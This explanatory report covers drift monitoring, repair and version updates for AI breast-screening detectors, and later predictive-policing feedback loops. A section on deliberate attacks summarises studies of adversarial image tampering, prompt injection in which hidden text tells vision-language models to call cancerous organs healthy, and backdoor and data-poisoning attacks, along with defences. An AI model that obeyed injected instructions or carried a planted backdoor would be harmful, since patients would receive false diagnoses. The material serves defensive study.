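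| Monthly | Score distributions by machine, age group and first or later visit; disagreements between the AI and radiologists who read without it; the share of flagged women who had cancer; a random sample of unflagged examinations | Smaller shifts, changes in who attends, readers deferring to the AI |
| Yearly | The share of screen-detected cancers that the AI flagged, pooled with other services; the same share for each patient group and machine; the mean and limits of every control chart | A substantial fall in sensitivity to cancers that radiologists can see |
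| After each screening round | Interval cancers and cancers found at the next screen, matched through the registry to the AI's earlier scores; sensitivity over the same length of follow-up as in the previous round | Cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed; changes in $P(Y \mid X)$ |

When a scanner, its image processing or the AI version changes, the schedule restarts for the affected machines, and staff watch the daily checks closely for the first weeks. After an alarm, staff should first check for causes they can confirm within hours, such as missing images or a new version number in the image headers. They should then compare the affected machine with the other machines and with the people who read its images.

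The last row of the table depends on records that the service may not keep. The platform that Luis and colleagues tested deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, and the researchers lost the image and score data from one of their two trusts before they could analyse them. If a woman's cancer appears two years after a normal screen, the service can count it as a miss by the AI only if someone still has her score, the threshold in force that day and the software versions of the machine and the detector. A service should therefore keep these records for at least one full screening round, plus the time the registry takes to report.

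## Repairing a cancer detector and checking its updates

An alarm shows that a measure has changed, but not why. Asking the vendor for a retrained model straight away is often the wrong repair. An engineer can fix a fault in the image feed, and a new threshold can correct for a shifted score scale. Retraining takes much longer than either and can introduce new errors. A service should first confirm the alarm and protect its patients, then find the cause, make the smallest repair that deals with it, and test the result.

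### The first hours and days

A quick check is to run stored examinations through the detector again. If the scores match those on file, the detector is unchanged, so the cause lies in the new images, the patients or the monitoring. If the scores differ, someone has changed the software or its settings.

Some apparent declines in accuracy come from how a service counts false alarms. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated doctors treating some of the patients flagged by a model that uses medical records to predict harm. When the treatment worked, the predicted harm never happened, so the correct warning counted as a false alarm. This lowered the model's measured AUC even though its predictive ability had not changed.

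A mammography detector is less affected by this, because a biopsy confirms the tumour before treatment starts. But the share of interval cancers it flags can mislead in a similar way. In Aberdeen, Mia flagged 47 of 138 past interval cancers. Had radiologists acted on those flags, they would have found some of the 47 at screening, and most of the remaining interval cancers would have been ones Mia missed. A service that tracks this share should therefore expect it to fall once the AI is in use.

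If the alarm reflects a real problem and patients could be harmed, the service should go back to having two radiologists read each case while it investigates. The Royal College of Radiologists lists temporary suspension, closer monitoring and extra sampling among the possible responses. In its example, disagreement between radiologists and an AI that detects collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two audits. The response is to review the affected cases and monitor the AI more closely, without shutting it down.

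Suspending the AI is hardest where it has replaced a radiologist. A service that screens 10,000 women a year would need people to do another 192 readings a week, so it needs to arrange for extra readers in advance. A second radiologist should also read the images of women who had only one human reader during the fault, which could be about 770 women if the fault lasted four weeks. If the fault clearly affects only one machine or one group of patients, the service can suspend the AI for just that machine or group.

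### A framework for judging drift

Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) grade drift by its speed, size, cause and likely impact to decide how strongly to respond. Their paper, *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (*BMJ Digital Health & AI*), gives the consensus of an expert group hosted by the MHRA, Britain's regulator of medicines and medical devices. A sudden, large change in a system used for diagnosis or triage may justify suspending it and notifying the authorities, while a slow, small change in a screening system may need only closer monitoring and a planned recalibration.

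To find the cause, users of the framework first check whether performance has fallen, then whether the patients or measurements have changed, and finally whether the labels or definitions have changed. Cancer screening programs often have to skip the first check, which can take years, and start with the images and machines.

The framework helps keep the response in proportion to the problem, and it rightly includes checking unexpected improvements too. But it gives no numerical limits for any particular use, and the group did not test it on a series of real incidents. Its diagram also shows each repair returning drift to zero, but at one London service the recall rate was still too high after the team reset the threshold.

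Rotalinti and colleagues class a change of threshold as concept drift, although moving a threshold doesn't change the relationship between images and disease. A team that took this definition literally might also look for a change in the disease when somebody had only altered a setting.

### Matching the repair to the cause

*PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, also advises finding the precise cause before choosing new thresholds, new training data or a new kind of model. The table applies that advice to mammography.

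| Cause | Typical signs | Smallest sufficient repair |
|---|---|---|
| Broken data feed | Missing scores, incomplete examinations, images in the wrong format | Mend the feed and rerun the affected examinations |
| Changed score scale | Scores shift on one machine, but cancers still rank above healthy cases as well as before | Set a new threshold for that machine |
| Unfamiliar scanner | Cancers and healthy cases overlap more on that machine | Retrain with images from it, and leave the AI off there until the new version passes |
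| Changed disease or definition | Errors cluster in one kind of tumour, or begin when the diagnostic rules change | Relabel old cases and retest; retrain or replace the model if it fails |
| Faulty AI update | Stored examinations get different scores after the update, and more of them are wrong | Return to the previous version |

An upgrade can change the detector's score scale or make the scanner unfamiliar to the detector. The service can distinguish these problems only by using confirmed cancers from the affected machine. If it has too few, it can set a provisional threshold but should keep two human readers until it has more.

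If a definition changes but the detector still does well on the relabelled cases, the software may not need to change. If the detector does poorly, the corrected labels should also be used in retraining, because old labels can preserve obsolete knowledge, as *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI* points out.

*PRIME 2.0* recommends repeating, after any repair, every test that was run before the first deployment. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI for tissue samples, recommends setting thresholds in advance for stopping the system, planning how to return to the old version, and validating the system again before it goes back into use.

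A service should **withdraw the system** when it cannot meet those conditions. This could happen because the detector no longer separates cancers from healthy cases and the vendor has no tested replacement, or because nobody can find the cause of a serious decline. If the cause is unknown, a threshold that seems to work could fail again without warning. If the detector performs badly on only one machine, the service need only stop using it for that machine's examinations, provided that staff can reliably route them to human readers.

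### How retraining can contaminate the labels

Retraining needs new labels, and the old model may have influenced them. Suppose new data include 100 tumours of a rare type and the old detector misses 30. If radiologists, reassured by the AI, find only ten of those 30, the other 20 are labelled healthy in the training set. The next model is then trained to classify that type of tumour as healthy in a fifth of its examples.

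*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) tested a general version of this problem. In each round, the procedure adds examples labelled by people, $H_t$, and examples labelled by the current model, $M_t$, to the existing training set, and then trains the next model on all of them:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} \cup H_t \cup M_t$$

The retrained classifiers became more accurate with more data, but their bias, a systematic difference between their labels and people's, also increased. The kinds of input stayed the same throughout, so the loop can occur without any change in the outside world. A hospital that checked only overall accuracy would have approved each of those updates.

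In medicine, successful treatment can also distort the labels. Researchers used data from 130,000 patients in two large hospital systems to simulate retraining models that are already in use. Performance fell severely, even when doctors used the models relatively little. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) examine the underlying problem in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. If a high score leads to treatment that prevents the illness, the patient looks low-risk in the new data. The retrained model then gives similar patients lower scores, and doctors may stop treating them. This matters more for models that predict who will develop cancer than for detectors that look for a tumour already present.

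A detector can influence its own labels, as a mammography project in Moscow shows. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (2025) describes Celsus, a Russian product used at 112 medical facilities. During live monitoring, the AI read each examination first, a radiologist read it second, and the radiologist's conclusion was treated as correct. Users agreed with the AI in 79.2% of 8,406 feedback responses, but they gave that feedback after seeing its answer. Training a later version on such conclusions would carry the AI's influence into the new version.

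Biopsies and cancer registries provide better labels, although a biopsy depends on someone suspecting cancer first. When a label requires human judgement, the people who assign it should not see the AI's output. For example, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes an update to a model that predicts delirium in intensive care, for which the assessors did not see the model's predictions.

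### Two versions of Transpara

Vendors also update detectors when nothing has gone wrong, and hospitals need to check those updates just as carefully. The Royal College of Radiologists reports an audit in which two versions of a lung-nodule tool analysed the same scans. The versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, their size measurements differed enough to change the follow-up. These differences alone don't show which version was right.

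In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran Transpara 1.7 and Transpara 2.1 on 117,709 examinations from two Norwegian centres and compared the results using known diagnoses. Version 2.1 had a changed architecture and more varied training data.

| Examinations given the top score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
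|---|---|---|
| 737 cancers found at screening | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| 200 interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| 3,071 false alarms by radiologists | 25.2% | 31.4% |
| All examinations | 10.1% | 10.7% |

Because both versions scored the same images, the cancers that moved into or out of the top category carry all the information about the difference. If $b$ cancers moved in and $c$ moved out, a simple test is

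$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

and a value beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be chance. Among cancers found at screening, 58 moved in and 11 moved out, so $z$ is 5.7. Among interval cancers, 23 moved in and 24 moved out, and $z$ is −0.1.

The new version did improve on the first group, but this does not prove that screening would improve, because radiologists had already found all 737 of those cancers without the AI. A higher score might have led to an earlier diagnosis only for the interval cancers, and the new version did no better on those overall. It also gave the top score of 10 to 189 more of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily. If a 10 makes radiologists more likely to recall someone, false alarms could rise. Larsen and colleagues did not measure how radiologists would respond.

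There is reason to expect some benefit from the new version. The AUC for both kinds of cancer combined rose from 0.908 to 0.928, so it ranks cases better as well as giving slightly more 10s. The two radiologists had disagreed on 23 of the 58 cancers that moved into the top category, with one of them judging the images normal. In a programme where the AI replaces one reader, a high score might prevent some of those cancers from being missed.

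### Cancers that the new version scored lower

A neural network stores what it has learned in one shared set of numerical settings. Training on new images adjusts those settings and can make the network worse at detecting tumours that are rare in the new data, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Including old examples of these tumours in each round of training reduces the risk.

The Norwegian comparison is the closest evidence here on forgetting in mammography, although it did not test for forgetting directly. Eleven cancers found at screening and 24 interval cancers lost their top score. Ten of the eleven found at screening were invasive, and six of those ten were grade 3, the most abnormal-looking grade, compared with about a quarter of all invasive cancers found at screening. Ten cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the change of architecture, rather than forgetting, could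 explain the lower scores.

Larsen and colleagues also report counts by tumour type. These can be combined to compare luminal A cancers, which usually grow slowly, with all other invasive cancers of known type.

| Invasive cancers with the top score | Total | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luminal A, found at screening | 416 | 359 | 390 |
| Other types, found at screening | 186 | 167 | 173 |
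| Luminal A, interval | 92 | 50 | 54 |
| Other types, interval | 92 | 34 | 26 |

All of the net gain came from luminal A cancers, where the number given the top score rose from 409 to 444. Among the other types, it fell from 201 to 199. Among interval cancers of those other types, five moved into the top category and 13 moved out. This is a good reason to repeat the comparison elsewhere, because the extra slow-growing luminal A cancers may matter less to patients than a few fast-growing ones. It does not prove that the update made anything worse, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten, and this is only one of several ways to divide the data.

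Score changes also affect which examinations a second radiologist reads. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 and sent examinations with a score of 10 to two radiologists and the rest to one. Under that rule, switching to the new version would remove the second reader for the 35 cancers that lost the top score and add one for the 81 that gained it. MASAI's results are therefore more direct evidence for the old version than for the new one, which became available for clinical use in December 2024.

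*An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* criticises judging updates on overall performance alone, because a model that is better overall can still make errors its users have never had to guard against. For example, a radiologist who has learned to trust version 1.7 on a certain kind of tumour will not know that version 2.1 handles it differently. The hospital should list the cases on which the two versions disagree and have radiologists review them before the switch.

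### Testing updates on PERFORMS

The PERFORMS scheme tests the people who read mammograms for Britain's screening programme. Each test set contains 60 difficult cases, with an unusually high share of cancers. According to *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, the organisers and a panel of experienced radiologists choose the cases and mark each tumour's position from the biopsy report. Since the answers are already known, a hospital could use such sets to test an AI update without waiting years for interval cancers to appear.

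Researchers tried this with two successive versions of Lunit's detector. They ran both on ten test sets totaling 600 cases and compared the results with those of more than 1,200 human readers who had taken the same tests between 2012 and 2023. The AUC was 0.93 for the old version and 0.94 for the new one, a difference that could be due to chance. Specificity was 87.4% for the old version and 88.2% for the new one, compared with an average of 79.0% for the readers. The new version's sensitivity was 88.7%, compared with 83.2% for the readers, and did not differ significantly from the old version's.

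The comparison between versions is more reliable than the comparison with human readers. Human readers know that a test contains many cancers, so they may recall more cases than they would at work, which would lower their specificity but not the AI's. Neither comparison predicts how the AI and a radiologist would perform together.

A result of "no significant difference" also doesn't prove that an update is safe, because a small test can miss a real decline. The hospital should decide beforehand how large a decline it would accept, overall and in each important group, and approve the update only if the test rules out anything worse. *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI* recommends such limits for model updates. Published evidence is often less complete than this. For example, *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* lists Transpara 1.5 and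 1.7 as tested on past images without radiologists, and gives no accuracy figures for either.

A fixed test set becomes less representative as practice changes. Mackenzie and colleagues warn that the images used to develop an AI system may predate a hospital's current equipment and differ from the images it produces. The same applies to test images. In Aberdeen, Mia's results on a test set made before the software upgrade would have been the same afterwards, even though its recall rate on new patients tripled. A fixed set also keeps its old labels when a disease's definition changes.

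If a vendor tests each new version on the same cases, sees the result, and keeps only the changes that raise it, the detector will gradually become tuned to those cases. The Moscow project reported that AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.91 over successive versions, and its accuracy test used 100 mammograms, half with suspicious findings. Some of that rise could reflect tuning if the developers were responding to results on the same small set.

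A hospital therefore needs **two test sets**. A fixed one, which the vendor never sees, allows fair comparisons between versions. A recent one, drawn from every machine in use, shows how the new version handles current images. When the organisers of a fixed set replace old cases, they should run each version on both the old and new cases for a while, so that they don't mistake a harder set for a worse detector.

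### Fixed models and continuous learning

Most of the repairs above are meant for a model that stays the same until someone reviews and installs a new version. A continuously learning model instead adjusts itself as new cases arrive.

The best argument for continuous learning is that it can correct mistakes quickly, whereas a fixed model keeps making the same mistake until its next update, even when the data to correct it are already available. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study in which 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets got worse over time, but cautions that this does not predict how many pathology tools will decline. Continuous learning should work best where conditions change quickly and the true answer arrives within hours or days.

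Predicting hospital admissions from emergency triage is such a task. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* compared a fixed model with regularly retrained ones over six simulated years. The fixed model had an average AUC of 0.875. Retraining every six months raised it to 0.893, but retraining every three months gave no further improvement (0.892), even though outcomes became known quickly.

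In breast screening, the labels that would correct a model's most important errors, its missed cancers, arrive years later. A model that learned continuously from a service with 80 cancers a year would receive one or two new cancers a week among about 190 examinations, most of them labelled healthy because nobody had yet found a cancer. Corrections for false alarms would reach the model long before corrections for missed cancers, which could push it towards flagging too few women. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) warn in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* that updates can amplify a model's existing errors unless developers take steps to prevent it.

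A fixed model is also easier to monitor. When its recall rate changes, the cause must be the images, the patients or the settings. If the model changes every week, staff cannot tell from the control chart whether a shift came from one of those causes or from the model's own learning, and no version stays in use long enough for the service to count its interval cancers. To investigate a missed cancer, the service would have to recover the exact version that read the images that day.

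The case for fixed versions is stronger in cancer screening. Updates need not take years, since regulators increasingly let manufacturers agree planned changes in advance, as *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) describes. A vendor can keep training a candidate model and run it on the hospital's current examinations without using its results in patient care. The hospital can switch once the candidate has passed both test sets, and keep the old version ready in case the daily recall chart triggers an alarm.

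## Deliberate attacks on diagnostic AI

Diagnostic systems can lose accuracy through deliberate attacks as well as through new scanners, changing diseases and faulty updates. An attacker can alter an image, hide an instruction in it or contaminate the data used to train the model. Many of these attacks affect one patient or one kind of case, so they barely change a service's average results.

### Who would gain

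Money is the most obvious motive. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that medical fraud in the United States cost up to $272 billion in 2011. Some providers already choose the billing codes that pay most. The paper predicted that insurers would start to require an algorithm to confirm certain diagnoses before paying, so anyone who could influence the algorithm's answer could influence the payment. Drug trials create a similar incentive when they use a scan as a proxy for the patient's response to treatment.

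*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) describes other motives. A claimant could fake an injury on a scan to collect disability insurance. An extortionist could alter a few scans in a hospital's archive and demand payment for revealing which ones. Someone could add cancer to a political candidate's scan, hoping the candidate would withdraw.

| Who | Aim | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Payment for unnecessary treatment | None beyond normal work, since the provider takes and submits the images |
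| Insurer | A reason to refuse payment | The submitted images, or the software that checks them |
| Claimant | An insurance payout | The claimant's own scan before the insurer sees it, or help from hospital staff |
| Drug trial sponsor | A favourable result | The trial's images |
| Extortionist | A ransom | Permission or ability to change files in the image archive |
| Someone targeting a patient | A missed or invented disease | That patient's scan before the radiologist reads it |
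| Insider with a grievance | A model that fails for some patients | A job that involves collecting or labelling training data |

A provider who owns the scanner can alter scans without breaking into a network, so network security does little against this kind of billing fraud. But entering a false billing code is easier than altering a scan, so the incentive to attack the software grows only as payers come to rely on it.

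### Altered images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model give the wrong answer. Finlayson and colleagues built classifiers for melanoma, collapsed lungs and diabetic eye disease, and report highly successful attacks on all three, both with and without detailed knowledge of the model. A radiologist who looks at such an image still sees the disease, so a disagreement with the AI may expose the attack.

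Mirsky and colleagues changed the visible anatomy instead. They used a generative model to add lung cancer to CT scans or remove it, and gave three radiologists 80 scans, 60 of them altered, without mentioning tampering. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added tumours. Where the researchers had removed tumours, the radiologists found cancer in only nine of 90 readings. They were right in 59 of 60 readings of unaltered scans. A detector that had won a 2017 competition diagnosed cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours and in four of the 30 with tumours removed. (These counts come from the paper's results table. Its text gives slightly different rates and claims that the attack fooled the AI every time.)

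The researchers then told the radiologists about the tampering and gave them 20 more scans. Added tumours still misled them in 60% or 70% of cases, and removed tumours in 87% or 90% (different passages of the paper give different figures). A cruder method, which pasted in a tumour from another patient, failed. One radiologist recognised all ten of these fakes, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

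*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) altered mammograms in a similar way. The alterations changed the detector's classification of 251 (69.1%) of the 363 test images it had originally classified correctly. Removing a cancer from the image changed the classification in 42 of 44 cases, and adding one changed it in 209 of 319.

Five breast radiologists then judged whether each of 436 mammograms, half of them altered, was real. They detected between 29% and 71% of the fakes. They were then trained by viewing 100 real images beside their altered versions. One radiologist's detection rate rose from 35% to 51% with little loss of accuracy on real images. Another's rose from 51% to 65%, but her accuracy on real images fell from 65% to 49%. The least experienced radiologist's detection rate fell from 44% to 27%.

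Even the best of these rates would be little use in a clinic, where almost every image is genuine. The reader who recognised 71% of the fakes before the training also mistook 6% of real images for fakes. If one image in 10,000 were altered, she would raise roughly 850 false alarms for each altered image she found.

More recent studies tested entirely synthetic images. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) reports that when 17 radiologists looked at X-rays without knowing that ChatGPT had generated some of them, only 41% noticed. Once they knew, they told real from synthetic with an average accuracy of 75%, while four general-purpose AI models scored between 57% and 85%. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports a separate study in which radiologists did worse on CT scans (70%) than on X-rays (91%). In both studies, more experienced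 radiologists did no better.

### Hidden instructions

Vision-language models accept images and text and answer in words. This makes them vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone other than the user adds an instruction to the input. A conventional detector such as Vara MG does not follow written instructions, so this attack mainly concerns general-purpose models.

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, used images, including scans, skin photographs, endoscopy and tissue slides, from 18 patients with obvious, confirmed cancers. They added instructions to call the organ healthy, some in text so small or faint that a person would probably overlook it. The table gives the share of lesions each model missed.

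| Model | Without an attack | With an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The attacker needs access only to the input, not to the model. Clusmann and colleagues give the example of images that reach a hospital on a disc from an outside clinic. They also tried to block the attacks by asking the models to behave ethically, which reduced the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but did not work for the other three models. Using a second copy of the model as a supervisor did not protect those three either.

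*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 100 video clips and eight tasks, including finding polyps during colonoscopy. When false text stayed on screen throughout the clip, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, and Qwen 2.5-VL's from 70% to 16%. Accuracy fell less when the text appeared only briefly. In a separate test on bleeding, text disguised as device information or set in small type was usually less effective than an obvious overlay. False text could also make the models report bleeding that was not there.

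Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates do not apply to current products. But a model that misses 17% to 41% of obvious cancers without any attack is unfit to diagnose cancer alone, however well a hospital protects it.

### Contaminated training data

One way an attacker can plant mistakes in a model is to create a backdoor. The model behaves normally unless an image contains a particular mark, known as a trigger, in which case it gives the answer the attacker chose. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), triggers worked at least 96.7% of the time, while accuracy on images without a trigger fell by no more than 3.3 percentage points. The images were of handwritten digits and clothing, which are much simpler than mammograms.

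A large training set offers less protection against poisoning than one might expect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 contaminated documents had a similar effect on language models of different sizes, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) apply this finding to hospitals in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*. In their example, an insider, such as a radiology technician or research coordinator who contributes data as part of the job, adds 250 images to a set of a million (0.025%). The resulting model misses early lung cancers in some groups of patients.

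Abtahi and colleagues estimate that detecting an attack would commonly take six to 12 months. They base this estimate on analysis rather than observed attacks, and they rate their confidence in the radiology scenario as medium. The best evidence that a fixed number of samples is enough to corrupt a model comes from language models, so the number needed to corrupt a mammography detector remains uncertain.

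In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training text for medical language models with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors but scored as well as clean models on the usual medical benchmarks. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers rose by 4.8%.

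### From the experiments to a hospital

To carry out a real attack like those in these experiments, someone would need access to a hospital's scans. Mirsky and colleagues gained this access by covertly connecting a device to a CT scanner in a working hospital, then intercepted and altered scans on the hospital's network. The hospital did not encrypt images in transit. Its software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the researchers that encryption was "not common practice" among its customers. Hospitals may have improved since 2019, but ransomware groups still regularly get into their networks.

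The reading conditions were less realistic. Radiologists in the CT study had only to look for lung nodules. Those in the mammography study saw single images at reduced resolution, whereas a screening examination normally includes two views of each breast, often with earlier images for comparison. An attacker would have to make a false tumour look consistent in both views. The detector was also weaker than many commercial ones, with an AUC of 0.82.

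Later tests would limit the harm from some attacks. If an attacker added a false tumour to a woman's mammogram, she would normally have a biopsy before treatment, though she might spend weeks in fear. Erasing a real tumour from the image is more dangerous because a normal result usually ends the investigation.

All this evidence comes from experiments and threat models, so it does not establish that anyone has altered a real patient's images to change a diagnosis. Abtahi and colleagues describe their own scenarios as projections, not documented incidents. But a lack of public reports would be weak evidence that no attack had happened. If an attacker successfully removes a tumor from a scan, the result looks like an ordinary missed cancer, and without a signature or a copy of the original file, investigators may have nothing to compare it with. Radiologists who suspect a fake may not report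 it, because they are often wrong. A hospital that pays a ransom also has reason to keep quiet. Hospitals would probably not know if their images had been altered, but that is not evidence that attacks are common.

### Why average performance looks normal

In the earlier example of a service that screens 192 women a week, the detector normally recalls 25. If someone hides one woman's tumour, it recalls 24, and the recall rate falls from 13.0% to 12.5%. That drop is well within the normal weekly variation, so a control chart cannot detect the attack.

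A backdoor can also have little effect on average accuracy. If a trigger appeared in 1% of examinations and concealed every cancer in them, sensitivity would fall only from 90% to 89.1%, and a test set without the trigger would show no fall. Even the true outcomes can mislead, because a cancer that someone erased from a mammogram would later be counted as an ordinary interval cancer. A service therefore needs to check each image and decision as well as monitor average performance.

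### Defences and their costs

**Signing images** is the most direct protection against tampering after capture. The scanner computes a short code from the image file and signs it with a secret key. The radiologist's software recomputes the code and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed even one pixel, the check fails. The DICOM format already supports signatures, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen a hospital archive use them. The hospital must manage the keys, make sure that every viewer and AI system checks the signatures, and re-sign images after legitimate processing. A signature cannot expose a change made before signing, so it offers little protection against a dishonest provider who controls the scanner.

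RSNA also recommends invisible watermarks, which tampering would disrupt. The watermarks add a little noise to the image, which Mirsky and colleagues warn could interfere with diagnosis.

**Access control** includes encrypting images in transit, keeping the archive off the public internet and limiting who can change files. These measures also make it harder to insert hidden instructions. The hospital may have to replace old equipment that does not support encryption. Staff with legitimate access can still misuse it.

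**Comparison with earlier scans** can expose a swapped image because, according to Finlayson and colleagues, many medical images are almost as distinctive as fingerprints. It does not stop a subtle change to the patient's own image, and it cannot help a woman who has no earlier scan. The checking software also needs access to old images, which creates another store of sensitive data to protect.

**An independent human reading** works well against hidden instructions and changes too small to see, provided the radiologist decides before seeing the AI's answer. Its main drawback is the extra time it takes the radiologist. It fails when the image itself shows false anatomy, because the radiologist and the AI see the same forgery. A repeat scan or a biopsy gives separate evidence but brings delay, discomfort and sometimes more radiation, so it makes sense only when a result is suspicious or the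 stakes are unusually high.

**Training on altered images** aims to make the model itself more resistant. The developer looks for the settings $\theta$ that minimise the average penalty $\ell$ after the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each image $x$ with label $y$:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\leq\epsilon}\ell(x+\delta,y;\theta)\right]$$

The limit $\epsilon$ sets how large a change the training covers. Searching for the worst change to every image makes training slower, and the resulting model is often less accurate on ordinary images. *Securing the Diagnosis of Medical Imaging* (2024) calls early work on such defences encouraging. But this training cannot restore a tumour that an attacker has erased, because the evidence is no longer in the image.

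Developers need to check for contaminated training data before the model reaches the hospital. They can record who supplied and labelled each image, and look for training examples that activate the network in an unusual way. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that ready-made tools for this are scarce in healthcare. *BAPLe++* (2026) tested a defence on four medical models with chest X-rays and tissue images. The defence weakened backdoors while largely preserving normal accuracy.

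Screening a language model's answers is another option. Alber and colleagues checked answers against a database of known medical relationships and caught 91.9% of harmful content, but nearly one warning in five was false. Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing several models from different vendors and having clinicians review cases where they disagree. They have not tested this in a clinic or worked out its cost, and a hospital would have to license and maintain every model it compared.

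## How patrols distort the crime data that direct them

The usual label in predictive policing is a crime record, and whether a crime is recorded depends partly on where officers were at the time. Police forecasts therefore have no independent check like the biopsy that can eventually show whether a cancer detector was right. A forecast that sends officers somewhere can also change the data behind the next forecast, which makes it an example of the performative prediction described earlier.

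### Reported and discovered crime

Police record some crimes because someone, usually a victim or witness, reports them, and others because officers discover them, for example by searching someone and finding drugs. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses account for about 80% of reports and police at the scene for about 6%. These shares vary by offence. Burglary victims often call the police, but the people involved in a drug sale rarely do, so officers discover most of the drug crime on record.

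Reports also leave out a lot of crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) applies national reporting rates to Baltimore's mix of offences and estimates that people report about 40% of crimes there. A reported crime then enters the data only if the police accept and record the report. The 2024 paper cites research from Kensington, where police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes.

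A rise in recorded crime can be a good sign. In the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the proceedings of a US workshop, Charlotte Gill of George Mason University points out that residents may report more crime when they get on better with the police. A programme that improves this relationship can therefore seem to be failing because recorded crime goes up.

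### Two areas with equal crime

Suppose two areas have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 12 incidents in the first and 8 in the second. Each day, one patrol goes to the area with more recorded incidents and discovers one incident there.

| Day | First area's record | Second area's record | First area's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| 10 | 22 | 8 | 73% |
| 30 | 42 | 8 | 84% |
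| 100 | 112 | 8 | 93% |

Every new record describes a real incident, and crime is still equal in the two areas. The first area's share of recorded crime rises because no officer is in the second area to discover anything. The forecast also seems to work perfectly, since the patrol finds crime every day where it is sent.

Suppose victims also report one incident a day in each area. The first area then gains two records a day and the second gains one, so the first area's share rises towards two-thirds. After 30 days the records are 72 and 38, and the share is 65%. The reports have made the error much smaller, but the share is still above the correct 50%.

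### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues analysed a less rigid rule, which sends the patrol to an area at random, with odds set by the records. They represent the records as an urn of red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day someone draws a ball, sends the only officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers an incident, another ball of the same colour goes in, which makes a return visit more likely.

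In the model, the system keeps only a count of incidents, and an officer who visits an area discovers crime at its true rate. The second assumption is generous because it rules out officers searching harder in some neighbourhoods than in others. In the first version of the model, the count includes only incidents that officers discover. The aim is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

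If the two areas have equal crime, A's share of patrols settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With 12 and 8 balls, that value averages 60% and usually falls between about 40% and 80%. Running the system longer does not correct the share to 50%, even though the areas have equal crime.

If two areas' crime rates differ at all, the share of patrols sent to the area with more crime approaches 100%. Ensign and colleagues give the example of an officer who has a 10% chance of encountering a crime on a visit to area A and an 11% chance in area B. B should receive about 52% of patrols but eventually receives all of them.

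This can take a very long time, however. If both areas start with ten records, the model's equations imply that B's share reaches 60% after about 1,400 records in total, ignoring chance. Reaching 90% would take more than 300 billion. The effect is much faster when crime rates differ more, or when the system discards old records so that each new one carries more weight.

Ensign and colleagues simulated such a case with drug crime in Oakland, California. They started from police records and used estimates of drug use as the true crime rate. They compared the two areas with the most records, the first of which should have received 56.7% of patrols. When the urn model lost about 1% of its balls each day, the first area's share of patrols rose towards 100% within 1,000 simulated days.

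Adding victims' reports weakens this loop. Suppose discovered and reported incidents have equal weight, and both occur in proportion to the true crime rates, $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$. A's long-run share of patrols, $x$, is then the solution of

$$x = \frac{x\lambda_A + \lambda_A}{x\lambda_A + (1-x)\lambda_B + \lambda_A + \lambda_B}$$

The numerator is proportional to the records that A gains each day, with discoveries in the first term and reports in the second. The denominator is the corresponding total for both areas. Only the discoveries depend on $x$, so the reports pull the share back towards the true ratio.

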